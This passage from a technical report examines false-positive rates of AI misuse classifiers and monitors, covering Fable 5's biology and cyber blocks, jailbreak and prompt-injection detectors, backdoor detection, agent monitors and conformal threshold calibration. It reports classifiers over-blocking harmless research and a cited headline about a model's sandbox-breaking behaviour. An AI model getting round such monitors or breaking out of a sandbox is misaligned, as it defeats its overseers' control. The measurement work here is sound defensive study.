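The prompted Gemini models answer yes or no and have no threshold to set, so the weights cannot have caused their errors. They still flag harmless security requests far more often than ordinary ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe miss the same share of short attacks, and Flash has the lower false-positive rate on ordinary prompts. An operator comparing overall rates would prefer Flash, although it flags about twice as many short security requests as the probe does.

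These rates come from small samples. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 1/149 for the short security prompts and 1/61 for the conversations, which implies that the selected probe flagged 10 of 149 prompts and 7 of 61 conversations. Those counts give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3% to 12% and 5% to 22%. The difference from ordinary prompts is clear, but the difference between short prompts and conversations could be due to chance.

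A higher threshold for security requests would reduce these false positives, but the probe would also catch much less misuse. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, the selected probe's error rates imply an AUROC of about 0.98 on short security requests and 0.90 on conversations. Under the same assumption, cutting the FPR to 1% would lower the catch rate from 91% to about 70% on short requests, and from 74% to about 31% on conversations. Of the invented groups described earlier, security conversations are closer to the overlapping group than to the shifted one.

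The team also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a Gemini model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. That measure gives hard negatives very little weight, so it doesn't show whether the cascade helped harmless security users. It may not have helped them, because Flash flags more of their short requests than the probe does.

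### Disputed labels

Part of the gap between subjects may come from the labels. Security and biology test sets contain many borderline requests, and some that annotators marked as benign may really be harmful. If m is the share of such mistakes among the requests labelled benign, then

measured FPR = (1 − m) × true FPR + m × catch rate

If the true FPR is 2%, the detector catches 90% of harmful requests, and 5% of the requests labeled benign are actually harmful, the measured FPR is 6.4%, more than three times the true rate. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one in 10,000 requests labeled benign is harmful, mislabeling adds less than 0.01 percentage points. Wrong labels therefore inflate the FPR most in the subjects where the measured FPR is already highest.

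The GLiGuard error analysis suggests that this happens in practice, since many of the apparent false positives it found arguably deserved a flag. Kramár and colleagues suspect labelling errors in their data too, although experts labelled the short security prompts. With only 10 false positives among 149 prompts, five wrong labels could account for half of the measured rate. A second expert could review every flagged "benign" request with little effort, but would also have to review some unflagged requests, because otherwise corrections could only lower the FPR.

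### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

That average did not show that the model blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Anthropic explained in August that this was intentional.

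Anthropic said it imposed the block because its tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The company also expected skilled attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to open the model to people in other fields first and accept many false positives in biology.

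*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test published under a pseudonym, gives some idea of what users experienced. The author took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, asked for only the letter of the answer, and counted how often the system returned a usage-policy error. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them in the same setup. The table adds exact 95% confidence intervals.

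| Subject | Questions blocked | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics combined | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to replenish an energy store after intense exercise. The answers seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so there is little reason to dispute labeling these questions harmless.

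Even with so few questions, the difference between biology and the unrelated subjects is far too large to be chance. There is only weak evidence for another result the author emphasises, that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The test covers one configuration at one moment, and the author warns that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. The test also uses exam questions, which are unlike most real requests.

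Practitioners had a less reassuring experience than the computer security result suggests. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security trade publication, that during early testing Fable 5 had routed routine work, including incident response, detection and basic forensics, to the older model. Lee gave no counts, so his account doesn't establish a rate. But Anthropic's policy treats incident response as benign, so blocks on it are false positives even by the company's own definition.

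The two observations are compatible because exam questions test knowledge, while Lee was asking the model to carry out work. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic had designed the cybersecurity classifier to stop offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance and moving through a network. According to Anthropic's later system card, the company weighted the training data for its cyber classifiers towards long agentic tasks because those enable widespread abuse. A classifier trained this way could easily allow a question about encryption but block a forensic investigation, so measuring the FPR for security with exam questions alone would miss such false positives.

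### The safety margin

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. In effect, the company lowered its blocking threshold to miss less misuse.

This kind of margin affects some subjects much more than others. Requests about cooking or tax law score so low that lowering the threshold flags hardly any of them. Harmless requests just below the old threshold are mostly about security or biology, so a wider margin mainly flags those.

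The wider margin was worth the extra false positives only if it caught enough additional misuse, and Anthropic has published only part of the information needed to judge that. According to The Hacker News, an internal test found that the launch classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though the test included no attempts to evade them. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 returned in July, after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. None of these figures compares the wider margin's catch rate with that of a narrower one.

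### Rewriting the rules and retraining

In August, Anthropic tried to make the biology classifier more accurate. The classifier's training relies on written rules about which content to block, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about dual-use research still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

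Unlike changing the threshold, retraining a classifier can reduce false positives without missing more misuse, because it can change which requests score high. Anthropic says its update did both, moving the boundary to block less and making the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company gives no catch rate for biology in its announcement, saying only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

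Without a catch rate, the reported 85% drop in biology fallbacks could reflect quite different outcomes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch involved research that Anthropic still wanted to block, and the other 90 were false positives. After the update, 15 fallbacks remain. If they include all 10 that Anthropic wanted to block, false positives fell 94%, from 90 to 5, and the classifier still catches everything it should have caught before. If they include only 5 of those 10, false positives fell 89%, from 90 to 10, but the classifier now misses half of what it used to catch.

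Interruptions were part of the reason users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic turned to cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Axios's claim is weaker because interventions include correct blocks and other users may have seen less improvement.

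Some of the change came from policy. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs. Anthropic considers those searches more typical of attackers, because defenders usually have the source. A person auditing their own code could therefore see fewer blocks even if the classifier were no better at recognising harmless work.

Anthropic also ran a test that comes closer to measuring an FPR for defensive cybersecurity work. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each system would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the difference from Opus 5 to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks. The result depends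 on how the language model sorted the sessions. If it excluded ambiguous sessions from the defensive group, the test left out some of those that the classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

In the same system card, Anthropic measured the share of harmful examples that the cyber classifiers flagged across its prohibited and high-risk categories, and reports that Fable 5.1 "fully saturate[s]" the test. Because the classifiers pass this test completely, it cannot show whether a narrower safety margin would have caught just as much. The testing by Trajectory Labs is more informative about what still gets through.

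In the system card's tests of harmless requests about sensitive topics, Fable 5.1 refused 0% through the developer interface and 0.34% in Anthropic's chat application. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional production safeguards, so the figures count refusals by the model itself but not classifier blocks or fallbacks, such as those a user doing security work might repeatedly trigger.

### Fable 5.2

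Anthropic reduced blocks again with Fable 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

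These figures again count all blocks, and Anthropic's statement that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones does not give the share of misuse they catch. If the biology reduction was in addition to August's and traffic stayed similar, about 9 biology fallbacks would remain for every 100 at launch. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, so many of the remaining blocks are probably deliberate.

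The remaining blocks reduced performance only slightly on at least one test of scientific work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards could have intervened in far more than 0.7% of tasks, because the fallback model may still complete a task and Mythos may fail it anyway. The benchmark also covers many sciences, so its average score could hide a large drop in biology. Researchers whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose can apply for Mythos through its verification programmes. These handle requests that retraining cannot help, because only the person's identity or purpose separates legitimate work from misuse.

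## Differences between product surfaces, traffic sources and heavy and light users

A detector can give different scores to two requests with the same language and subject because they came through different products, such as a chat application, a coding agent or a developer's own software. Each product adds its own material to the user's words and attracts its own kind of traffic. Longer sessions also make a false positive more likely, even if the scores don't change, because each additional request could be wrongly flagged.

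### What a product adds to a message

In June 2026, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, typed only "hello" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and got a reply from a weaker model. Fable 5's classifier triggered on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, an article from The Register. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, summarises Famulare's explanation that Claude Code sends its own instructions, tool descriptions and the names of connected servers with every request. One of his servers had "Global Burden of Disease" in its name, and the biology classifier seemed to be reacting to text like this rather than to the greeting.

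This is one user's diagnosis from launch week, when Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology queries. But it fits how the company's classifiers work, since they also check material the user didn't type. A user with no connected servers could send the same greeting without any epidemiology vocabulary attached.

Agents also produce inputs that a detector may never have seen in training. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for AI agents that includes a classifier trained to spot prompt injection in ordinary text. In the system's strictest configuration, this classifier wrongly blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, with a confidence of 1.00. A language model that evaluates harder cases blocked 4 more. Raising the threshold can't fix the classifier's errors, because those actions already have the maximum score. The default configuration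 sends those types of action straight to the language model. It blocked none of the 50, although a sample that small can't rule out a true false-positive rate of around 6%.

Even a guardrail designed for agents can produce more false positives when request templates and source formats change. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested one that relies on text similarity, using thresholds at which it flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models. The guardrail also produced no false positives in an earlier test that reused the same request templates. With new templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from the other. Templates and formats changed together, so the test can't show which mattered more. Zero flags among 192 replies would normally suggest a true false-positive rate below about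 1.6%, but only for replies of the same kind.

A different channel doesn't always change the false-positive rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared guards on text prompts and on prompts sent through a second, non-text channel. A multimodal guard's block rate was 85 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for ordinary benign prompts in one channel, and 88 points higher in the other. With deliberately difficult benign prompts, the gap shrank to between 18 and 23 points in both channels. The difficulty of the benign prompts therefore affected this guard's false-positive rate far more than the channel did. Two text-only guards had a false-positive rate of 0% in the second channel only because they blocked nothing there, including harmful prompts.

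### Curated prompts and real users

Researchers often set thresholds on tidy collections of instructions that don't resemble what people type into a chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the resulting error for five jailbreak detectors. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 benign and malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters. HiddenDetect detects signs of refusal in the activations, and a linear probe learns from labelled activations. The baseline, windowed perplexity, measures only how unusual the text is.

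The team ran each detector with four open chat models, making 20 combinations. They set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then tested the thresholds on 500 prompts each from WildChat and ToxicChat, two collections of real chatbot messages.

The FPRs of 11.6% to 27.2% mentioned earlier were MTK's on ToxicChat. On each of the two real-user datasets, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations had an FPR above 5%, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 was only 0.2 percentage points above it on WildChat. The exception on both datasets was HiddenDetect on Mistral, whose threshold was too strict.

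The next table gives the linear probe's results. The catch rates are averages over twelve jailbreak families, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a threshold set for a 5% FPR on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

| Guarded model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Catch rate, Dolly threshold | Catch rate, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
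| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise because only about ten of them score above it. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that the FPR would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded 9%. When the team set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The small size of the Dolly sample therefore doesn't explain the gap.

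Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe may come from their reference data, which included other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts on these detectors, which lowered the threshold. But windowed perplexity doesn't use reference prompts, and its FPR on ToxicChat was still 12.2% to 17.4%. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak wording also made little difference. The experiment didn't hold subjects constant, so some of the gap may exist because chatbot users ask about different things.

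Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the FPR back close to 5%, but on Llama-2 the linear probe's mean catch rate fell from 95% to 71% and MTK's from 97% to 57%. The earlier catch rates were high largely because the threshold flagged far more harmless prompts than intended. At a stricter FPR target of 1%, none of the four detectors that read a model's internals had a mean catch rate above 42% on any model.

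Sometimes a change in traffic only shifts the benign scores, and a new threshold is enough to correct for it. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives an example from detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. It measures how often a model accepts text drafted by a smaller model, and a low rate is suspicious. Clean prompts averaged about 0.68 on a news summarisation dataset and 0.83 on school mathematics problems, but prompts containing the trigger averaged far below both.

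Real traffic from one service may still be a poor guide to another. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one Anthropic classifier so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, but it refused only 0.038% of production traffic. A lower threshold could have caught more misuse while keeping production refusals at 0.1%. Testing a detector on a different product surface from the one used for training, as Kramár and colleagues did with their Gemini probes, can reveal some of these differences before deployment.

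### Counting requests and counting sessions

An FPR usually counts requests, but a user may care more about whether a conversation or an agent's task gets interrupted. If a detector flags each harmless request independently with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR per request | 5 requests | 30 requests | 200 requests |
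|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 33% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% | 87% |

An equal false-positive rate per request still burdens heavy users and agent products more, because they make more requests. At a rate of 0.2% per request, someone who asks a chatbot five questions per session will encounter a false positive in about one session in a hundred. An agent that makes 200 requests to complete a programming task will encounter at least one in about a third of its runs.

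A false positive can also affect the requests that follow it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a conversation in its apps stays on the weaker model after an automatic switch unless the user changes it back. Suppose the FPR is 1%, flags are independent and the user never switches back. The weaker model would then answer, on average, about 14% of the requests in a 30-request session and 69% in a 300-request session. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, the API returns a stop reason when a classifier blocks a request, which could halt an agent running unattended.

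### When flags come in clusters

Flags within a session are unlikely to be independent, because people often ask several questions about the same subject and text that triggered a detector once may stay in the conversation. Anthropic warns that switching back to the stronger model can cause another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation. If Famulare's explanation is right, the material that Claude Code attached could trigger the classifier in every session, whatever the user typed.

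Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the limits on how much this can matter. If every request has the same FPR p, then for any pattern of correlation

p ≤ P(at least one flag) ≤ min(1, n × p)

With a 1% FPR and 30 requests per session, between 1% and 30% of sessions contain a flag. The share is 30% if no session contains more than one flag, and 1% if the detector flags every request in some sessions and none in the rest. Clustering reduces the number of people affected but makes the product close to unusable for some of them.

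Differences between users produce the same effect. Suppose security engineers send 2% of all harmless requests, and a detector flags 25% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is about 1%. If all sessions have 30 requests and flags are independent within each group, about 16% of sessions contain a flag, compared with 26% if the detector flagged everyone at the same rate. But nearly every security engineer's session contains at least one flag, with an average of 7.5 per session.

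### Comparing published rates

Developers publish flag rates in different units. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, less than 5%, is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is a share of queries. The two figures would be hard to compare even in the same unit, because the systems covered different subjects and both figures include correct flags.

Converting the session figure to a per-request rate would require knowing how long the sessions were and how the flags clustered. If every session had 30 requests and 5% of sessions contained a flag, the share of requests flagged could range from 0.17% (if each affected session contained one flag) to 5% (if the classifiers flagged every request in those sessions).

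An average over sessions can also hide a large difference between products. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that a 5% rate is comfortable for chat but means something else for an agent that works for hours. As an invented example, suppose 90% of sessions are chats with 2 requests and 10% are agent runs with 200. If classifiers flag each request independently with probability 0.3%, about 0.6% of the chats and 45% of the agent runs contain a flag, which averages to about 5% of all sessions.

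The share of customers a safeguard affects can differ from the share of traffic it affects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* describes a safeguard in Fable 5's June system card that limited help with building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If these interventions had been spread at random, an organisation sending 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of at least one. The much lower share of organisations affected suggests that a few customers received most of the interventions, as one would expect for such a specialised activity.

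Some papers report the share of alarms that are false, which depends heavily on how common misuse is. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from several agent monitors concerned safe trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task). The paper calls this a high false-positive rate (FPR), but the FPR is the share of safe trajectories that trigger an alarm. For a monitor with an FPR of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, about 52% of alarms are false if 1% of trajectories are harmful, and about 92% are false if only 0.1% are harmful.

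### Setting thresholds for whole episodes

An operator who wants to limit interrupted sessions can set the threshold on sessions. A session contains a flag if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so Gao takes the highest score from each harmless episode in the calibration set and uses those scores to set the threshold. An episode could be one conversation, one agent run or several attempts at the same task, depending on what the operator wants to protect from interruption. This method accounts for clustering of flags without a separate estimate of how strongly they are correlated.

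The method needs many independent episodes, and extra requests from the same episode don't count. Gao requires 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is within a budget α. The strictest threshold the data can offer is the highest score among m harmless episodes. That threshold is too low if all m scores happen to fall below the level that a fraction α of future episodes will exceed, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability to 5% or less requires

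m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A false-alarm budget of 10% needs at least 29 harmless episodes, 5% needs 59, 1% needs 299 and 0.1% needs 2,995. In a test with agents that operate websites, Gao had only 23 independent harmless task templates, too few for a 5% or 10% budget. The procedure therefore set no usable threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, because any monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero.

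A monitor calibrated on enough episodes can still exceed its false-alarm budget if future traffic is different. Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. Each episode was ten attempts at one task, and it counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered the monitor. With 100 harmless calibration episodes and a 10% budget, an activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 new episodes (18.7%), while a text-based monitor and a combination of the two each did so in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test episodes had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result as bad as the activation monitor's would have been about 0.2%. On two benchmarks where each episode was a single request, the activation monitor stayed within the same budget, with false-alarm rates of 2.0% and 8.7%.

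A session-level threshold doesn't equalise false-positive rates (FPRs) across products whose sessions differ in length, because long sessions have more chances to produce a high score. If flags are independent, keeping interruptions to 5% of sessions requires a per-request FPR of about 0.17% for 30-request sessions and 0.026% for 200-request sessions. Products with different session lengths therefore usually can't have both equal per-request rates and equal per-session rates. A per-session target makes more sense when one flag can ruin a long agent run, and a per-request target makes more sense when a flag affects only one answer.

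An acceptable overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate in one application. At the 5% budget, Gao's text-based monitor raised false alarms in only 2 of the 75 harmless AgentDojo episodes (2.7%), but both were among the 14 episodes involving Slack, the workplace messaging service, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are weak evidence that the monitor's false-positive rate is higher for Slack. Gao doesn't claim to control the rate within each application, because several had too few episodes to calibrate and evaluate a separate threshold.

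## Setting a separate threshold for each group with Mondrian conformal prediction

Giving each group its own threshold is the most direct remedy for unequal false-positive rates (FPRs), but the operator has to choose each threshold using a limited sample of benign requests. Mondrian conformal prediction sets each threshold so that the expected FPR in every group is at most a chosen target. It is a type of conformal prediction, a family of methods that provide error guarantees for any model's scores without assuming how those scores are distributed.

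Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the Mondrian version of conformal prediction in 2003, naming it after the painter Piet Mondrian, who divided canvases into rectangles. Vovk (2012) explains its purpose in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* with the example of a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. Both men and women could object if its error rate were described as 5%. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* that the method's guarantee holds exactly in finite samples, but that the groups must not overlap.

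### The algorithm

The operator first fixes the detector, the groups and the target FPR, α. The remaining steps are the same for each group:

1. Collect n benign requests from the group that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Use the score at position k as the group's threshold. If k is greater than n, set the threshold to infinity.
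5. Flag a later request from the group if its score is above the threshold.

With 500 benign Swahili requests and a target FPR of 1%, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 495.99, so k is 496 and four calibration scores lie above the threshold. The expected FPR is 5/501, just under 1%. An ordinary 99th percentile would use the 495th score, which gives an expected FPR of 6/501, or 1.2%.

Papers often state the same rule using a p-value. For a new request with score s, p = (k + 1) / (n + 1), where k is the number of calibration scores at or above s. The detector flags the request if p is at most α.

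The target FPR can differ between groups. For example, an operator might accept 2% in biology but only 0.2% in general chat. If every group has the same target, the overall FPR is also within that target on average, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates.

### Why the expected rate stays within the target

Exchangeability means that the n benign calibration requests from one group and a future benign request from the same group are equally likely to appear in any order. If no two scores are equal, the future request's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, from lowest to highest.

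The detector flags the future request only if it scores above the kth calibration score, which puts it among the top n + 1 − k of the n + 1 scores. Therefore

P(flag | benign, group) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). Tied scores can only lower the probability, since the detector doesn't flag a request whose score equals the threshold.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove the general version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Their proof also implies that if all the data are exchangeable, the data in each group are too. The operator can therefore apply the rule to each group without further assumptions, provided the groups were fixed without looking at the calibration scores.

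The proof does not show that the detector is good at catching misuse. A detector that scored every request at random would also have an expected FPR of at most 1%, but it would catch only about 1% of misuse.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. For example, the conformal adjustment would not have fixed the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated instructions. Separate thresholds remove one source of mismatch, changes in the mix of groups. The Swahili threshold is still valid if Swahili traffic doubles, but it may not be if Swahili speakers start asking about different things.

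### Why only benign requests enter

An FPR is a rate among benign requests, so the future request in the proof must be comparable with benign calibration requests. Mondrian groups can depend on the true label as well as on the request, and each group here is a set such as "benign requests in Swahili". Statisticians call this kind of guarantee label-conditional.

If the calibration set included harmful requests, the threshold would control the share of all requests flagged rather than the false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of a group's requests are misuse and all of them score above every benign request. A threshold that flags 1% of all requests would catch only a fifth of the misuse, even though a lower threshold could catch all of it without flagging any benign requests.

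Harmful requests wrongly labelled benign cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If 5 of the 500 Swahili requests are really misuse and have the five highest scores, the 496th score, which sets the threshold, is the lowest of those five. The threshold then lies above all 495 benign scores, so the detector easily meets its FPR target but misses misuse it could have caught. Checking the labels of the few dozen highest-scoring calibration requests would fix most of this, because labelling mistakes among the low scores barely move the threshold.

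The method calculates each threshold from harmless requests alone, so it does not guarantee any particular catch rate. In the first section's invented overlapping group, a threshold that meets the false-positive guarantee misses nearly two thirds of the misuse.

An operator with enough labelled misuse can run the same procedure on harmful requests to get a second threshold with a guaranteed expected catch rate. Vovk describes label-conditional prediction as a way to control both kinds of error, but some requests then get no clear answer. In the overlapping group, the threshold is 3.33 for a 1% FPR and 1.36 for a 95% catch rate. About 35% of benign requests and 58% of misuse score between these thresholds, and the operator would have to send them to a human reviewer or a stronger classifier.

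### The average rate and the rate an operator gets

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. An operator draws one set, fixes one threshold and then lives with whatever FPR that threshold has. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of this realised rate. If the requests are independent and no scores are tied, it is a beta distribution:

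realised FPR ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)

With 500 calibration requests and a 1% target, the realised FPR follows a Beta(5, 496) distribution. Its mean is 5/501, just under 1%, but the realised FPR has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.3% and 2.0%. The next table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

| Benign requests in the group | Rank of the threshold | 95% range of the realised FPR | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
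|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 37% |
| 500 | 496 | 0.3% to 2.0% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 991 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 9,901 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 49% |

More calibration data brings the realised rate closer to the target but doesn't make it less likely to exceed the target. With a very large calibration set, the realised rate is about as likely to be slightly above the target as slightly below it.

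An operator who wants confidence about the particular threshold in use can run the same procedure with a stricter target. With 500 requests, the operator must set the threshold at the second-highest score to be 95% confident that the realised FPR is at most 1%. The expected FPR then falls to 2/501, or 0.4%. This stricter target needs at least 299 requests, the minimum Gao calculated for a 1% budget.

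*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, notes that this stronger guarantee tends to decrease detection power. For the invented groups, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.4% would reduce the catch rate from 95% to about 91% in the main traffic and from 37% to about 26% in the overlapping group.

When the target is low, the choice of formula greatly affects the guaranteed limit on the realised FPR. Vovk gives a simple bound that adds √(−ln δ / 2n) to the target, where n is the number of requests and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a 1% target, 500 requests and δ = 5%, the limit is 6.5%. The exact binomial calculation, which Vovk also gives, lowers it to 1.8%.

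Both calculations require independent requests, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. The operator must also fix α in advance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains that some procedures that test many items together need a bound that holds for every α at once, rather than only for one preset α.

The more groups an operator calibrates, the more likely it is that at least one will exceed its target FPR by chance. If an operator calibrates 20 groups with 500 benign requests each and a 1% target, about nine of them will have a realised FPR above 1%, and there is a 43% chance that at least one will be above 2%. Even if the operator requires 95% confidence that each group meets its target, there is still a 64% chance that at least one group exceeds it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026)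 makes this objection to separate calibration and divides the accepted chance of failure among the groups. Dividing a 5% chance equally among 20 groups would leave 0.25% for each, and every group would then need at least 597 benign requests for a 1% target.

Separate thresholds can fail to narrow the differences in coverage between groups when the groups are small. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted how Americans would answer a five-level question about the effects of AI. Each prediction was a set of answers meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. They compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for 12 groups defined by race and education, each with 32 to 355 calibration respondents. Across 100 random splits of the data, the gap between the highest and lowest group coverage for their strongest model averaged 13.5 percentage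 points with a single threshold and 14.7 with separate thresholds.

This is consistent with the guarantee. Black college graduates had the lowest average coverage with the single threshold, 86.7%, and separate thresholds raised it to 92.5%. But the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of 12 noisy figures in each split, so it grows when thresholds become noisier, even if every group is close to its target on average. Much of the gap also comes from sampling error in the small test groups, which no choice of threshold can remove. An operator who recalibrated every week would see similar swings in the FPR of languages with little data.

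### Infinite thresholds

The threshold is finite only if k is no greater than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A target of 1% requires at least 99 benign requests in the group, and a target of 0.1% requires 999. With 98 requests and a 1% target, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 98.01, so k rounds up to 99, but there are only 98 scores. The threshold is then infinite, so the detector never flags anything in that group. Its FPR of zero satisfies the guarantee, but its catch rate is also zero.

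On a dashboard that tracks only false positives, such a group would look better than any other, as Burmese would with OpenAI's moderation service.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* that a cleverer formula would not avoid the problem. Their argument applies to false positives as follows. Suppose a rule sets a finite threshold from n low benign scores. Consider n + 1 benign requests in random order, n with those low scores and one with a score above the threshold. With probability 1/(n + 1), the high-scoring request is the future one, so the rule sets its threshold from the n low scores and then flags a benign request. If n + 1 is less than 1/α, this happens more often than the target allows.

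The result applies to any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own data and must work for every possible distribution of scores. It does not rule out using data from other groups, as most remedies for small groups do.

Many of the test sets described so far are too small for strict targets. Kramár and colleagues had about 149 short harmless security prompts, enough for a 1% target but far too few for 0.1%. Their 61 harmless security conversations would give an infinite threshold even at 1%, and so would the 32 harmless examples per language that Aziz and colleagues used.

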